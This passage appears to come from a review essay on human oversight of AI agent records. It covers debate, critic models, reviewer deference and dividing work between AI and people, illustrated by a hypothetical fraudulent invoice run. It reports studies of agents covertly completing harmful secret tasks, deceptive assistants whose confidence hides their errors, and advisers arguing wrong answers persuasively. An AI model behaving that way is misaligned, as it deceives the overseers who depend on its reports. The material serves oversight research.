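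The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed any part of the AI's argument took this as support for its conclusion. A reviewer of the invoice run could likewise confirm that Northgate's invoice was genuine, that the goods had arrived and that the amount was right, and become more confident that a payment to a fraudster was correct.

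### Two AI systems on opposite sides

If one AI adviser is too persuasive, a second could argue against it. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. They based the proposal on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, again when only the debaters could see the text. When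 judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably help. Recchia and colleagues add that in the 2024 experiments, a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate because judges agreed with it more often, even when it was instructed to defend the wrong answer.

Debate might be useful for reviewing long agent runs, because a record that nobody has time to read resembles the hidden text. One side would say that the agent had matched both invoices, and the other would say that it had changed a bank account because of one email, but neither could say whether Northgate had really changed banks.

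Carro and colleagues tested debate on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong claim half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges, so its true accuracy after debate could be from about 47% to 67%. Debate evidently corrected some wrong beliefs, but judges' accuracy afterward may have been no better than chance.

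Combining judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion added nothing to what people had gained from the debate itself. A firm with several reviewers for a risky run should therefore collect their verdicts before they confer.

An AI judge could also replace the person, but the results conflict. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs correctly judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised one AI judge's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance.

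| Experiment | Judges | Alone | With help | The AI alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 4 | 57% | 75% | 66% | 25% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 4 | 49% | 77% | 67% | 25% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 192 | 55% | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues, AI answer and web search | 106 | 73% (10 other people) | 73–74% | 75% | 50% |
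| Carro and colleagues, debate | About 92 | 41% | 58% | Not applicable | 50% |

### Critics and their false criticisms

A critic looks for faults in existing work rather than answering the question itself. By 2022, Saunders and colleagues had studied models that criticize their own output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticize programs written by AI. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

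The people in those teams therefore mainly removed false criticisms, which they could do because they understood code. A compliance officer who reads that an agent "failed to validate the API response" may have no way to tell whether the criticism is real or important.

Few experiments measure how often criticisms are false. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of people and AI systems looking for faults in screen designs, 17% to 18% of the AI systems' findings were false, compared with 0% to 14% for human inspectors. The AI systems reported that straight labels were misaligned, and that features were missing when nobody could have judged this from a screenshot.

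Even a low rate of false objections adds up over a long record. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), AI critics that checked individual steps by agents operating screens agreed with experts on about 90% of 200 steps. Suppose a much better critic wrongly objected to only 1% of sound steps. About 13% of sound 14-step runs would still contain a false objection. The invented firm's reviewers would then see roughly 1,300 wrongly flagged runs a week, along with 20 bad ones.

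### Tests on agent records

Very few experiments have given people AI help with an agent's record and then scored their verdicts. *DiLLS* (2026) had people diagnose failures by teams of agents, but had no answer key to score their diagnoses against. The eight users in *XAgen* (2025) rated the helpfulness of a tool that points to the agent at fault. Their ratings don't show whether they identified the right agent.

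In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) scored people, including ten who worked in product management, design or data annotation rather than in technical engineering jobs. Each person diagnosed three failed runs by a coding agent: one from the raw record, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured report that contained a diagram, a cause and suggested repairs.

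| | Cause identified, non-technical | Cause identified, programmers | Time, non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 18% | 42% | 12.8 minutes |
| Raw record and chatbot explanation | 52% | 68% | 7.1 minutes |
| Structured report | 76% | 89% | 4.2 minutes |

People without technical jobs who read the report did much better than programmers who read the raw record. This is the most direct evidence that AI help can make a record usable for such reviewers. But everyone knew that the run had failed, so the experiment measured whether people could diagnose a failure, not whether they could detect one. It also included no successful runs, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Most of the failures in Joshi's collection were conspicuous because the agent ran out of attempts. The software that classified failures for the reports was right about 82% of the time, and people who read the reports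 scored close to that, so they may largely have repeated what they had read.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest set of agent records judged by laypeople, 106 records of agents doing office chores such as sorting email or booking travel. In 71 of them, the agent had also completed a harmful secret task, such as leaking private information. Online workers had to say whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. Their majority answer was right on 42% of the test records, and GPT-5-mini was right on 58%. Both scored below the roughly 67% that someone would have got by calling every record suspicious.

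The researchers gave people the model's two most likely answers with reasons, but tested this on only six agent records, too few to support firm conclusions. The share of correct verdicts rose from 22% to 44%, while the model alone was right on five of the six. The participants were not experts in any of the subjects, and the researchers had removed the agents' private reasoning from the records because it made the deception too easy to spot.

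The mistakes are more informative than the scores. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. The Northgate payment is an example of everyday fraud.

### How help backfires

An AI critic may miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both run on the same model, so it too may accept "confirmed by supplier" without question. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which an AI system checked reviews of a scientific paper. The system raised several objections to the human reviews, but it gave its own review a score of 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

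New evidence can help a reviewer more than another opinion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI judge that finds failures missing from an agent's final report by opening the agent's files and running its code. The judge must support each objection with a line number, a file name or an exact figure, so a reviewer who can't read code can at least have someone check the reference.

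The judge may also defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied what an AI fact-checker showed online workers who were judging whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Workers who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided workers where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Workers who saw only search results and quoted passages scored 79% where the AI was right, compared with 71% unaided, and 64% where it was wrong, compared with 62% unaided. The same display for the invoice run would show the email and the empty call log, without a verdict.

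Deference also undermines the case for using several reviewers. In the peer-review study, four people who rated a paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. If a firm's reviewers all read the same AI critique before they vote, their votes are no longer independent.

Flags can also change what reviewers report when it is unclear whether the reviewers have become more accurate. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), company reviewers checked AI-made advertisements for scenes that showed the product wrongly. When AI findings were on the screen, a majority marked 58% of the scenes as wrong. Reviewers who couldn't see the findings marked 26% on average. The findings may have helped reviewers notice real faults or led them to accept doubtful ones. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the first is a majority vote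 and the second is an average. Reviews took a median of 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without.

Too many objections may eventually stop people reading. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), recipients of AI reviews at a large AI conference complained that long-windedness and nitpicking made extra work for them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each referral draws on. In its simulations, referring more actions to a tiring person helps up to a point and then does harm. Nobody has yet measured where that point lies for real reviewers.

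False alarms do less harm when software receives them. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five AI supervisors watched other agents work, and one of the five interrupted 8 of 25 runs that were going well. The interruptions did almost no damage because the agents usually went on to finish the task.

### Dividing the work or checking the verdict

Suppose the firm has a checking program and a compliance officer. It could show her the program's verdict on each run, such as "acceptable, 94% confident", and ask whether she agrees. Or it could divide the work. The program would check that the amounts match, that each call succeeded and that the agent used the right database. The officer would decide whether anyone had authorized the change to Northgate's account and whether one email was an acceptable reason for it.

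The best evidence for dividing work between AI and people comes from Jain and colleagues, although they divided it by case rather than by type of question. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that matched. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people.

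| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences unaided | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences from its evidence | 91.3% |

People read only the 15% of sentences that the AI was unsure about, and together they did better than either people or the AI alone. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it would fail. On the sentences it was unsure about, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of people working without AI help was right 71.3% of the time.

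Xu and colleagues tried the same method on their broader collection and gained almost nothing, scoring 69.3% compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence didn't indicate which ones. On the records of deceptive assistants, including the office agents, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A firm that sends its officer only the runs with low confidence scores might therefore never show her the Northgate payment. Choosing runs by type of action would be safer, because she would see every change of bank details regardless of the software's confidence.

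Dividing the work by type of question has had less testing. Xu and colleagues had a model split each item into about nine smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This seemed to help with looking up facts and with long texts, although the groups were tiny. On deception, none of the final answers were right, because the smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An automatic division of the invoice run could likewise produce questions about amounts and delivery notes but none about authority, so the firm should write the officer's questions itself.

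Nobody has compared the two arrangements with compliance officers. The evidence against having an officer check the AI's verdicts is stronger, since people repeatedly deferred to wrong answers in experiments, even when they had time, money and web access. The case for dividing the questions between her and the AI is partly an inference from their different strengths. A scientist quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found AI reviews of papers very good on technical matters, while human reviews made points "that can only come from years of experience". An officer's knowledge of company policy and past dealings with a supplier is of that kind.

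Someone still has to check the software's share of the work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a proposal for hospitals, recommends that AI judges screen everything, that people review the flagged cases, and that people also check the AI judges regularly. At the manufacturer, an engineer could do those checks on a sample of runs, so the officer wouldn't have to vouch for database queries she can't assess.

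The most useful kind of AI help may also change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues went back to their pool of workers, the average unaided score had risen from 75% to 83%. Quoted evidence no longer helped these more practised workers, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than having no help. A firm that tests its reviewers with and without AI help in their first month would need to repeat the test later, and might find that it should remove some of the help.
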